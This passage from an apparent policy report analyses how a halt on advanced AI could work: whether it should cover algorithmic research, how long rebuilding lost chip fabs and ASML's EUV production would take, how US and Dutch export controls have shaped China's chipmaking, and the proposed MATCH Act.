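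The effect of a halt therefore depends on its timing as well as on the number of chips. A halt before AI can do most AI research would probably slow algorithmic progress, but after that point the existing chips can run AI systems that do the research. Scher and colleagues want to stop before then, partly because governments would otherwise have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which is much more intrusive.

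### Should a halt cover research too?

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They give three reasons. First, if better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, the clusters that inspectors have to find will shrink until ordinary home computers are dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and don't think anyone should. Second, progress can jump, perhaps with little warning. The transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at that rate. Third, some approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

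Four months earlier, three of the same researchers had taken a more relaxed view in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). They described a moratorium on chip production and called research restrictions a helpful extension that "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades", depending on how soon the moratorium starts.

The two positions are compatible only if research slows a lot without new chips. If compute requirements kept falling by a factor of 3 each year, they would fall by a factor of 3.5 billion in twenty years, and hardly anyone thinks today's chips are that far short of AGI. If research effort levelled off instead, the growth model above gives a factor of between 40 and 320 over the same period, and it is quite possible that today's chips fall short by that much. The July claim therefore holds only if companies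 stop expanding their research and AI doesn't take it over. Neither seems likely under a halt that affects only the fabs, so the later position is safer.

Restricting research has serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues themselves call it controversial and normally a bad idea, and hope to keep it narrow. That would be difficult, because useful ideas come from all over computer science. Byte-pair encoding, one of the innovations on Barnett's list, adapts a data-compression method from the 1990s. Another, FlashAttention, rearranges how a chip moves data in and out of memory. A ban would have to cover such work to prevent many of the gains, and would then reach well beyond AI.

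A halt could also block some of the safety research it is supposed to make time for. Training models on human ratings of their answers began largely as safety work, but it also made models much more useful. An official deciding whether to permit a similar project would have to guess whether it would do more to make models safer or more useful.

Enforcing limits on algorithmic research would depend on watching people, since Barnett's figures imply that limits on chips would not stop much of it. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and would rely on interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. But nuclear weapons also need material that is hard to make, while a new training method can be sent by email. Scher and colleagues respond to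 the worry about authoritarian surveillance by arguing that racing to superintelligence would concentrate far more power in a few hands, which will persuade only people who think superintelligence is coming.

Secrecy would also make limits on computing power harder to set. Researchers now publish many of their methods, so outsiders can estimate how fast compute requirements are falling, and governments could adjust their limits. Under a ban, any work that continued would be done in secret, and officials would know less about how small a cluster could be and still be dangerous.

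An imperfect ban could still cause a long delay. If it cut the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, the run in the example would take 22 years instead of eight to shrink to 16 chips. One discovery as large as the transformer would shorten that by almost five years.

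## How long would it take to rebuild lost chip production?

The time needed to rebuild lost chip production depends mostly on whether the makers of chipmaking machines survive. If they did, AI chips could probably return within three or four years. If the world lost the toolmakers as well as the fabs, it might take six to fifteen years. If it lost only the toolmakers, existing fabs would keep running on the machines they already have. Nobody has ever lost a leading-edge chip industry and rebuilt it, so these estimates are based on how long recent fabs took to build, the history of EUV, and much smaller losses to fires, floods and earthquakes.

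### Rebuilding the fabs

To open a fab, a company has to build clean rooms, install hundreds of machines, train people to run them, and then find out why many of the first chips are defective. Recent plants show how long this takes when the rest of the supply chain is working normally.

| Plant | Process | Announced | Construction began | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, Taiwan | 5 nm | Before 2018 | January 2018 | First half of 2020 |
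| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan | 12 to 28 nm | November 2021 | April 2022 | December 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | May 2020 | April 2021 | Late 2024 |
| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | 18A | March 2021 | September 2021 | Late 2025 |

TSMC took a little over two years to get from the start of construction to production in Taiwan, two years and eight months in Japan, and about three and a half years in Arizona. It has been building fabs in Taiwan for decades, often with the same contractors. In Arizona it had to find new contractors and learn new rules. In 2023 it blamed delays there on a shortage of people who could install the equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan. The plant in Kumamoto, Japan, went up quickly because crews worked around the clock, but it makes older types of chip and needs no EUV machines.

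Some projects have taken much longer. Samsung delayed its plant in Taylor, Texas, from 2024 to 2026, and Intel has delayed its Ohio fabs from 2025 to 2030 or later. Both companies were short of customers. After a worldwide loss of fabs, customers would pay very high prices for chips, so TSMC's plants are a better guide to how long rebuilding would take.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) draws a more pessimistic lesson from the 2021 chip shortage. Carmakers built about 11 million fewer vehicles that year, at an estimated cost of $210 billion, although cars use only about a tenth of the world's semiconductors and don't need leading-edge ones. TSMC promised to invest $100 billion in new fabs over three years, and Samsung $116 billion over ten, but new fabs could not end the shortage quickly. Part of the delay was by choice, however. According to *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023),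 even older fabs must run near full capacity to pay for themselves, and demand for their chips fluctuates, so manufacturers thought it unwise to build more for a temporary shortage. They would have little reason to hesitate if every leading-edge fab were gone.

Some of the work can overlap. A company can order machines and train staff while the builders are still at work, so the total time is roughly

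$$T = \max(T_{\text{building}},\ T_{\text{machines}},\ T_{\text{training}}) + T_{\text{installation}} + T_{\text{yield}}$$

where the last term is the time it takes to get enough working chips from each wafer. The building takes perhaps eighteen months to two years, and installation and yield together take another year or more. Getting the machines sooner doesn't help if the clean room isn't ready for them.

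Training could be the slowest of the overlapping steps if no fabs were left. TSMC sent the American engineers it hired for Arizona to its Taiwanese plants, many of them for a year or more. After a worldwide loss, there would be no working plants to train in, and experienced staff would matter more than anything a company could buy. Scher and colleagues count about 900,000 employees at the main AI hardware companies but think that only a few thousand researchers may be crucial. If those people survived, companies could divide them among the new sites.

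Yield would recover more slowly for AI chips than for most others. If defects land at random on a wafer, the chance that a chip of area $A$ escapes them all is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where $D$ is the number of defects per square centimetre. A mature leading-edge process has a $D$ of around 0.1. A phone processor of one square centimetre then comes out perfect 90 percent of the time, and an H100 processor, which covers about 8.1 square centimetres, 44 percent of the time. In a new fab with five times as many defects, the phone processor falls to 61 percent and the H100 to under 2 percent, or about one per wafer.

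Nvidia reduces losses from defects by putting spare sections on each processor and switching off the faulty ones, and designers could also split a large processor into several small chips. Still, a rebuilt fab would probably make good phone chips well before it could make AI processors at a reasonable cost. Yields improve much faster at a fab that copies a working one. TSMC's Arizona plant, which used a process the company already ran in Taiwan, reached comparable yields early on.

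### Replacing the EUV machines

ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use in 2026, and it shipped 48 in 2025. At that rate, replacing the whole fleet would take

$$\frac{314}{48} \approx 6.5 \text{ years.}$$

ASML is already working faster than that. It sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and at its capacity of about 65 for the year, it would replace the fleet in just under five years. If it expands to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, as it plans or is considering, it could do so in three and a half years. It would also need fewer machines, because new ones process more wafers. Assuming, as before, that the existing machines average 180 wafers an hour, about 246 new ones at 230 an hour would match them, and ASML could deliver those in just under three years with the expansion.

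AI chips need only a small part of this fleet. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* estimates that a large fab with 10 EUV machines processes about 100 advanced logic wafers an hour, assuming about 15 EUV steps per wafer. Running 70 percent of the time, it would process about 610,000 wafers a year, enough for 37 million processors the size of an H100's. Even if half of them failed, the fab would produce more than the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents that the industry sold in 2025. ASML shipped 10 EUV machines every two and a half months that year.

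High-bandwidth memory would need some EUV machines too, though Micron has made the memory chips for one generation of it without EUV. Including memory, a few dozen machines would probably be enough to bring AI chip output back to its 2025 level, if governments gave AI priority over phones and laptops. ASML could make that many in less than a year. So if the toolmakers survived, the date of the first AI chips would depend on how long it took to construct the buildings and improve the yield, and the number of EUV machines would limit how fast output grew after that.

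The fleet calculation could also be too optimistic. Jacobs's *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* reports that each machine takes months to assemble, that a single missing part can hold up final assembly, and that ASML struggles to find enough engineers in the Netherlands. ASML's customers would have to provide clean rooms and electricity for every machine. Each new fab would also need DUV machines, and IO+'s *ASML beats forecasts, lifts outlook as AI demand surges* (2026) puts ASML's capacity for immersion DUV machines at around 130 a year, with 30 percent more planned for 2027.

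Buyers normally also have to wait in a queue for machines. ASML's standard EUV machines are nearly sold out through 2027, according to Reuters' *Analysis-ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*, and some customers are asking about orders for 2030. After a loss of fabs, the queue would matter much less, because the buyers at the front would have nowhere to put their machines. A government could send those machines to whichever site was ready first.

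The speed of rebuilding would also depend on funding. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, written when TSMC's revenue was $14 billion a year, Gwern doubted that chipmakers could survive the destruction of one or two of their fabs. TSMC now takes in more than $100 billion a year and could afford to replace a fab or two. But a company that lost all its leading-edge fabs would lose most of its income too, and governments would probably have to finance the rebuilding.

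### Losing the toolmakers

If ASML and its main suppliers were the only companies to stop work, the fabs would keep running until their machines broke down for lack of ASML's engineers and spare parts. It is harder to estimate how soon anyone could build EUV machines again.

EUV lithography took more than thirty years to develop. Hiroo Kinoshita and his colleagues at the Japanese company NTT projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. American national laboratories and a group of companies led by Intel took up the work in the 1990s. ASML sent its first full-size prototypes to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers started using EUV in volume production only around 2019. The light source caused much of the delay. Chipmakers wanted about 250 watts of usable light, but some early machines produced around 10.

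The people rebuilding ASML would know that the machines work and which designs failed, and they would have 314 finished machines to study, so they would not have to repeat all the development done since the 1980s. If the company had lost its factories but kept its people and drawings, four or five years seems a reasonable guess for rebuilding. New buildings would take about two years, and the suppliers would then have to make the equipment that polishes and measures the mirrors before they could make the mirrors themselves.

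If the people were gone too, the thirteen years from ASML's first prototypes to volume production would be a better comparison. The United States found how hard it can be to repeat a process without the people who used to run it when it tried to make more Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads. It had made Fogbank until 1989 and then dismantled the plant. In 2000 it decided that it needed more. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old records, but the material did not come out right. They learned only after most of a decade that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, and that the workers who made the first batches had never known it was there.

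Making ASML's machines takes many more steps than making Fogbank, and thousands of suppliers know things about their own parts that ASML doesn't. But several of those suppliers would probably survive any disaster, and ASML has clean rooms in the Netherlands, the United States, Germany and South Korea. A partial loss would take much less time to repair than a total one.

If the fabs were gone as well, most of these delays would come one after another. Builders could put up new fabs while ASML recovered, but the fabs couldn't be equipped until ASML was making machines again, and installing the machines and raising yields would take another year or two. The first new leading-edge chips would therefore take about six or seven years if the experts survived and perhaps fifteen if they didn't.

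Output would then grow slowly. ASML sold only 11 EUV machines in 2017 and about 310 over the nine years through 2025. A rebuilt ASML might increase output faster because it would already know how the machine works, but restoring the whole fleet could still take most of another decade. The older fabs, which make chips for cars and household appliances, would still be running. Many have immersion DUV machines, so they could start making weaker AI chips much sooner, as China's chipmakers already do.

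### What accidents show

Chip plants lose production to accidents quite often. The table's figures for losses in 1993, 2010 and 2011 come from *Slowing Moore's Law*, and those for 2021 come from *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023).

| Event | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant, Japan, July 1993 | At least 60 percent of the world's supply of a resin for chip packages | Alternatives within a week, the plant itself after more than four months |
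| Earthquake, Taiwan, September 1999 | Several days of production and many unfinished wafers | Most fabs near normal within a few weeks |
| Power fault at a Toshiba memory plant, December 2010 | A fifth of the plant's output for the quarter | Two days |
| Floods, Thailand, October 2011 | Plants at the centre of a quarter of the world's hard-drive capacity | About 11 months for the number of drives shipped |
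| Winter storm at Samsung's Texas plant, February 2021 | About 71,000 wafers | About six weeks |
| Fire at Renesas, Japan, March 2021 | $171 million | Four weeks to restart, about three months to full capacity |
| Fire at ASML's Berlin plant, January 2022 | Part of one building that made machine components | Weeks, with no significant effect on the year's deliveries |
| Earthquake, Taiwan, April 2024 | About $90 million at TSMC | More than 70 percent of TSMC's machines within ten hours |
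| Storm at the Spruce Pine quartz mines, North Carolina, September 2024 | Most of the world's supply of the purest quartz | About two weeks |

Nothing on the list took more than a few months to recover except the hard-drive plants, which are not chip factories. But a plant can lose much more production than its downtime suggests. Toshiba's plant returned to full operation after two days, about 2 percent of a quarter, but lost 20 percent of the quarter's output. Wafers spend months in a fab, and an interruption can ruin many that are partway through.

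These recoveries were quick because the damage was small and nearly everything else in the industry was still working. The Renesas fire burned about 5 percent of one clean room, yet returning to full capacity took three months, even though carmakers sent staff to help and toolmakers hurried to deliver new machines. The closure at Spruce Pine lasted two weeks, and silicon makers, who melt silicon in crucibles made from its quartz, had stocks to draw on. TSMC's buildings withstood the 2024 earthquake, and its EUV machines were undamaged.

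The 2020 fire that gutted Asahi Kasei's chip plant in Nobeoka, Japan, comes closer to a real loss. The company couldn't clean up and restart within a few weeks, so it asked other chipmakers to produce its designs. Makers of audio equipment were still short of its chips more than a year later. If every leading-edge fab were lost, no other chipmaker could take over their production.

The Thai floods show that prices can take longer to recover than production. Hard drive shipments were back to normal by September 2012, but the data-storage company Backblaze did not pay its pre-flood price per gigabyte again until September 2013. Industry forecasts had said the recovery would take between three months and a year. Gwern saw no sign that prices would catch up with their old downward trend, even though research had presumably continued during the shortage. He predicted only that they would resume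 falling at the old rate from their new, higher level, but in August 2014 a dollar bought less than half the storage he had predicted. The floods were not the only cause, since mergers had left only three manufacturers and buyers were moving from desktop computers to tablets. But the case does suggest that a rebuilt chip industry would pick up roughly where it had left off, several years behind where it would otherwise have been.

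### "A generation" and "a decade"

In 2021, Yudkowsky was asked about destroying every fab, and he replied that people would have rebuilt them "a generation later". The question didn't mention the toolmakers. If a generation is about 25 years, that is far too long for rebuilding the fabs alone. It would be too long even for rebuilding both the fabs and the toolmakers, unless most of the experts had died or a wider collapse had left nobody able to pay for the work. He may have been imagining such a collapse, since the question was about nuclear weapons.

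The ten years he mentioned in the same comment would fit a loss of both fabs and toolmakers, but that is still two or three times too long for a loss of fabs alone, at least for producing the first AI chips. Gwern estimated that recovery from a loss confined to one country and its neighbours would take "years rather than decades", because the industry would rebuild elsewhere and expand its remaining fabs. The building times of recent fabs support that estimate.

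Scher and colleagues describe building a new supply of chips as "a lengthy and conspicuous process" for a rogue group trying to make AI chips after a halt without help from the rest of the industry. If "lengthy" means a decade or more, the evidence supports them, because such a group could not buy machines from ASML and would have to redo much of the development of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. A state that could still buy the machines might do it in three or four years. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would therefore require the United States and China to approve any sale of chipmaking equipment, even to another member.

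Rebuilding would also be slower after a long halt. If fabs and toolmakers stayed closed for twenty years, their engineers would retire or move to other work, and the industry would be in much the same position as the Americans who tried to remake Fogbank. The delay could easily be several times as long as after a two-year closure. This would make a long halt harder to undo by mistake or in a hurry, but people who need chips for ordinary purposes would also have to wait longer for them once it ended.

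Better algorithms would shorten the time for which any of these delays held back AGI development. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, existing chips would be 81 times as effective for training after four years. A four-year delay in chip production would therefore achieve little unless AGI needed far more than 81 times the compute that existing chips could supply at the start, or research also slowed.

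### Wartime spending and help from AI

Governments might treat the loss of the fabs as an emergency on the scale of a war. In 1942, Japan's conquests in Asia cut the United States off from about 90 percent of its natural rubber. American companies made about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941. By 1944 they were making more than 700,000 tons a year, after the government paid for the plants and got competing companies to share their patents. But chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, so the case is closer to losing fabs than to losing ASML's know-how.

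Money could speed up much of the work. Builders could work day and night, as they did at Kumamoto, and governments could waive permits and start several sites in case some failed. ASML expected to invest only about $2.2 billion in property, equipment and infrastructure in 2026, according to Jacobs, far less than the industry spends on AI data centres. A state could also pay for second suppliers of every important part. With such effort, a new fab might take about two years, roughly as long as TSMC needed in Taiwan without an emergency, and rebuilding ASML might take perhaps three or four years if its experts survived.

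Extra money does less to shorten waiting times. If a wafer takes three months to pass through a fab, engineers who need to see the finished chip to correct a problem get only about four attempts a year. They can test single steps faster and move urgent wafers to the front of the queue, but some problems show up only at the end, and hiring more engineers doesn't make the wafer arrive sooner. The months ZEISS needs to make each mirror impose a similar limit.

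AI could help with some of what money can't buy. The existing chips would still be running after a loss of fabs, so engineers would have the AI systems of that time to search old records, design parts and work out why chips were failing. Let $P$ be the years that a project spends on building, polishing and waiting for wafers, and $E$ the years it spends on solving engineering problems. If AI makes the engineering $s$ times faster, the project takes

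$$T = P + \frac{E}{s}$$

years. Suppose a world that had lost both its fabs and its toolmakers needed 12 years, five of them for physical work and seven for engineering. An AI that made engineering ten times faster would cut the total to 5.7 years, and even a perfect one could not get it below five. For a fab that took four years, with one year of engineering, the saving would be less than a year. AI would therefore shorten the longest delays most, and the split between $P$ and $E$ in this example is only a guess.

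Robots could eventually speed up the physical work too, but that is further off. An AI that could replace the best engineers at ASML and ZEISS would already be close to AGI. By the time it had helped restore chip supply, its developers would probably have found more direct uses for it, including research into the next AI.

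## What have export controls shown about getting round a chokepoint?

The United States and its allies have spent years trying to stop one country, China, from making advanced chips by denying it the machines it needs. This is the closest thing to an experiment on chokepoints. Chinese factories still make only a small share of the world's AI chips, but they make them without any EUV machines. Most of the AI chips in China came from abroad.

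### How the controls grew

The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to China. Controls on DUV machines took much longer, because selling them to Chinese fabs was a large and legal business.

The table mostly follows the dates in Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay that draws on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials. The rules classify immersion DUV machines by overlay, the error a machine makes when it lays one pattern on top of another, so a smaller overlay is better.

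| Date | Measure | What China could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands blocks exports of EUV machines | All DUV machines |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts AI chips and 11 types of American chipmaking equipment | All DUV machines, and weaker AI chips |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less | Less precise machines, and some of the best ones under licence until January 2024 |
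| October 2023 | The United States requires licences for machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nm, if they are going to advanced fabs | The same machines for other fabs |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adopts the 2.4 nm limit | Machines for fabs that officially make older chips |
| December 2024 | The United States extends its rules to more foreign equipment made with American technology | Older machines for companies not on American blacklists, and repairs |

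Japan tightened its own rules on chipmaking equipment in 2023. The American rule of October 2023 was unusual because it covered Dutch machines. The United States normally claims authority over a foreign product only if American parts make up more than a certain share of it, but this rule set the share at zero, so a single American part was enough.

Chinese chipmakers used the gaps between these dates to stock up. China's share of ASML's immersion DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. Chinese fabs had fewer than half of their present 340 or so DUV machines at the end of 2023, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, so more than half arrived after the Dutch controls on DUV had begun.

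A planned worldwide halt would likely prompt a similar rush to buy. If governments negotiated in public for two years, chipmakers could use that time to buy machines and AI companies could use it to buy chips. The rush for machines would probably be smaller in proportion, since ASML has already sold nearly all the EUV machines it can make through 2027.

### Advanced chips from older machines

A DUV machine cannot print lines closer together than about 76 nanometres, measured centre to centre, in one exposure. To get them 38 nanometres apart, a fab can print every second line, etch those into the wafer, and then print the missing lines in the gaps. It can also print one set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, which leaves two thin walls where each line stood, or four if the process is repeated.

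Overlay matters most for the first method. If lines and gaps should both be 19 nanometres wide and the second set of lines is printed 3 nanometres off, the gap is 16 nanometres on one side and 22 on the other. Errors like this can short-circuit a chip or slow it down.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometre chips made without EUV by 2022. A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV has to double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical ones, according to Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). They estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many hours of immersion-machine time per wafer as TSMC does.

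A larger loss comes from chips that don't work. If processing a wafer costs $W$, $n$ chips fit on it and a fraction $Y$ of them work, each working chip costs

$$c = \frac{W}{nY}.$$

Industry insiders put the yield from this approach at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80, according to the Hindustan Times article. Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20 percent for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, and a cost 40 to 50 percent higher than for TSMC's equivalent process. If that cost is per wafer, a working SMIC chip costs about three times as much as TSMC's when SMIC's yield is 40 percent, and about six times as much when it is 20 percent.

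Paying six times as much would not deter a government that wanted the chips. TSMC reportedly charges around $17,000 for a 5-nanometre wafer, or about $350 for each working processor the size of an H100's. At six times that price, the processor would cost about $2,000, a small part of the roughly $25,000 that a finished H100 sells for. The low yield hurts China more by limiting how many chips it can make than by raising their cost.

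It is less clear how much further the method can go. In September 2024, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected Chinese companies to reach 5 nanometres and perhaps 3 with DUV machines, though the results would get steadily worse and the process would make no economic sense, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. David Dai of the broker Bernstein now thinks they have reached the limit of their present equipment and "are not able to shrink any more", according to the Hindustan Times article.

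### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei, which designs most of China's domestic AI chips, reportedly shipped 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025. Most of them contained TSMC-made processors that Huawei had stockpiled before American sanctions took effect. Huawei aims to get 1.6 million processor dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) from Chinese fabs in 2026. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate China's current output at 1 to 2 percent of the American-led industry's capacity.

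That share looks about right. Huawei's 910C chip joins two dies and performs roughly 80 percent as many operations per second as an H100, so 1.6 million such dies would equal about 650,000 H100s. If the world's stock of AI chips grows by 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as projected earlier, Huawei would account for 2 percent of that growth. Nvidia's B300 sales in the third quarter of 2025 alone provided twice as much computing power as Huawei's 1.6 million dies would.

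A shortage of lithography machines probably doesn't explain why China makes so few AI chips. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 or so immersion machines Chinese companies bought in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre wafers. About 80 Ascend dies fit on a wafer, so making 1.6 million working dies would take 50,000 wafers at a 40 percent yield and 100,000 at 20 percent. That is a few percent of the wafers the machines could support in theory. Many of the machines make memory or older chips instead, and no fab runs at its theoretical speed, but those reasons alone can't explain so wide a gap.

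Memory, packaging, yield and the other equipment in a fab are more likely than DUV machines to limit China's output of AI chips. Fedasiuk and Torres themselves name memory and packaging as China's other two bottlenecks. The American restrictions of December 2024 also covered high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies were only beginning to make. So a ban on further DUV sales might not reduce China's output for years.

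China also gets AI chips from foreign companies. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, not counting smuggled ones. About 2.7 million were chips Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules, and 1.9 million were Huawei's. TSMC had made the processors in many of Huawei's chips, so Chinese fabs had probably produced well under half of the total. The projection is rough, partly because Washington stopped Nvidia's sales to China for some of that year.

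The American government has since let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. Smuggling adds to China's supply, but the amount is uncertain and Epoch AI's estimate spans a wide range. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China.

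### China's own lithography machines

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Two people with knowledge of the project said the team had finished it in early 2025. The builders had made it many times larger than ASML's machine to get more power, and it filled nearly an entire factory floor. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

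Former ASML engineers built it, many of them recently retired and working under false names. They used parts from older ASML machines, bought on second-hand markets and sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together while cameras at their desks recorded every step.

The main gap was the optics. The team had struggled to get mirrors comparable to ZEISS's, and the ones they had still needed a lot of refinement. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The dates have slipped before. The CSIS paper had earlier described reports of a Huawei prototype intended for 5-nanometre production by 2026 and volume manufacturing by 2027.

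Making a working chip on a prototype is also a long way from volume production. ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype, in 2001, to the first commercial chips. China will probably need less time because it can copy parts of finished machines. Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis and a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China's project was no doubt technically feasible and that only the timeline was in question. He would look for a light source that was powerful enough and ran reliably without contaminating the machine.

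Chinese EUV light sources are still too weak for commercial machines, which need hundreds of watts. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype that it said produced more than 15 watts and could run for over 100 hours, according to the Russian-language article *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). The start-up expects series production in three to five years, which looks optimistic because ASML took about seven years to get from 10 watts to 250.

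*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes South Korean experts who doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China may be publicizing its progress to persuade Washington that US export controls are futile. He said China also announced a DUV machine a few years ago, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

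China has made more progress on DUV since then. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, has started making immersion machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. At 20 a year, replacing the 340 or so foreign machines would take 17 years.

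The Shenzhen project also shows how well a state can hide this kind of work. It was part of a six-year effort involving thousands of engineers, yet when Fouquet said publicly in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV, the prototype was already running. Such projects are harder to track than ASML's own machines, because ASML can list every EUV machine it has delivered but nobody keeps a list of laboratories trying to build one.

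### The suspected missing machine

In spring 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked ASML's leaders whether one of its EUV machines could have reached China. ASML replied that it had counted all its EUV machines and none were there. Anonymous officials in Washington then said they had evidence that ASML had sent Chinese customers special transport equipment and other components for use with EUV machines. They showed no records, saying the information was sensitive, and Jacobs reports that they did not claim to have proof of a machine operating in China. ASML denied having shipped any EUV-specific equipment there.

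Hindustan Times' *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said in July that his government was not investigating the claim. Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, but some believed that components could have got there through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Some people briefed by officials called the allegation "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

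The suspicion about components fits what Reuters had reported six months earlier about the Shenzhen prototype, though second-hand parts from older machines would explain that prototype without any EUV shipment by ASML. A buyer could study a complete machine more easily than use it, since it might not be able to keep the machine running for long without ASML's engineers.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill that US senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would close most of the gaps in the table. It would require the US government to negotiate with allies for 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to get them to match American restrictions. If that failed, the Commerce Department would have to restrict foreign equipment, including immersion DUV machines, on its own authority.

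The bill would also require companies to get licences for repairs, software updates and technical help for machines already in designated Chinese plants. Officials would normally refuse these licences, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026. It called the provisions that reach beyond American territory "unacceptable" and said export controls must remain a national decision, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On a visit to Beijing on 25 November, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said the Netherlands was focused on stopping the bill. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop it.

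By early December the bill had not become law. Its sponsors were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes, and the chairmen of three House committees had called for this on 12 November. Lawmakers had become keener to act because of a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials suspected of working for China. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

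In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 percent. He campaigns on the issue, and his figure covers several bills, so the chance for the MATCH Act alone may be lower.

### Does ASML give the Netherlands leverage?

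Dylan asked whether a small country that controls a chokepoint can use it to influence a stronger one. He chose the talks over DUV machines between 2022 and 2024 because ASML is so hard to replace that this should be the easiest case.

Some of the history suggests that the Dutch had influence over the controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers first, which the American official Alan Estevez called a "down payment" towards getting allies to act. The Dutch then took months to introduce their rules and let ASML keep shipping to China under licence.

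Dylan's interviews led him to doubt it. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to hurt Chinese chipmaking, and the American and Dutch governments had agreed on the Dutch timetable in advance. Washington could also have used its foreign direct product rule from the start. The rule, which one former official called a "pistol on the table", lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology or software. The Biden administration held back mostly because it valued its alliances. None of the former American officials Dylan interviewed gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

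ASML depends heavily on the United States. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, it builds EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries, it could seriously harm the United States, but it would also wreck ASML and invite pressure in other areas, such as finance or security. Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage only if the stronger country can't easily replace it, would lose more than the middle power from a cut-off, and can't escalate beyond what the middle power can withstand.

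The talks are limited evidence because the Dutch never threatened to withhold EUV machines, which shows that they were unwilling to try it but not that they were unable. Dylan also interviewed officials who had served under Biden, and other governments may bargain differently. The MATCH Act will be a better test if it passes, since the Dutch government now opposes Washington openly.

If Dylan is right, the United States has more control over ASML's exports in practice than the Netherlands does. A Dutch government that wanted to halt AGI development could not do so for long against American wishes, but the United States might be able to stop ASML from supplying almost any other country.

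### The dispute over servicing

Restricting new sales would still leave China with the many machines it already has. ASML's immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which the company often does on site in China. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that ending this service would significantly degrade the Chinese fleet in a year. IO+ estimates that yields would suffer after 12 to 18 months. Fedasiuk and Torres also want servicing restricted, and warn that the existing machines could otherwise run indefinitely.

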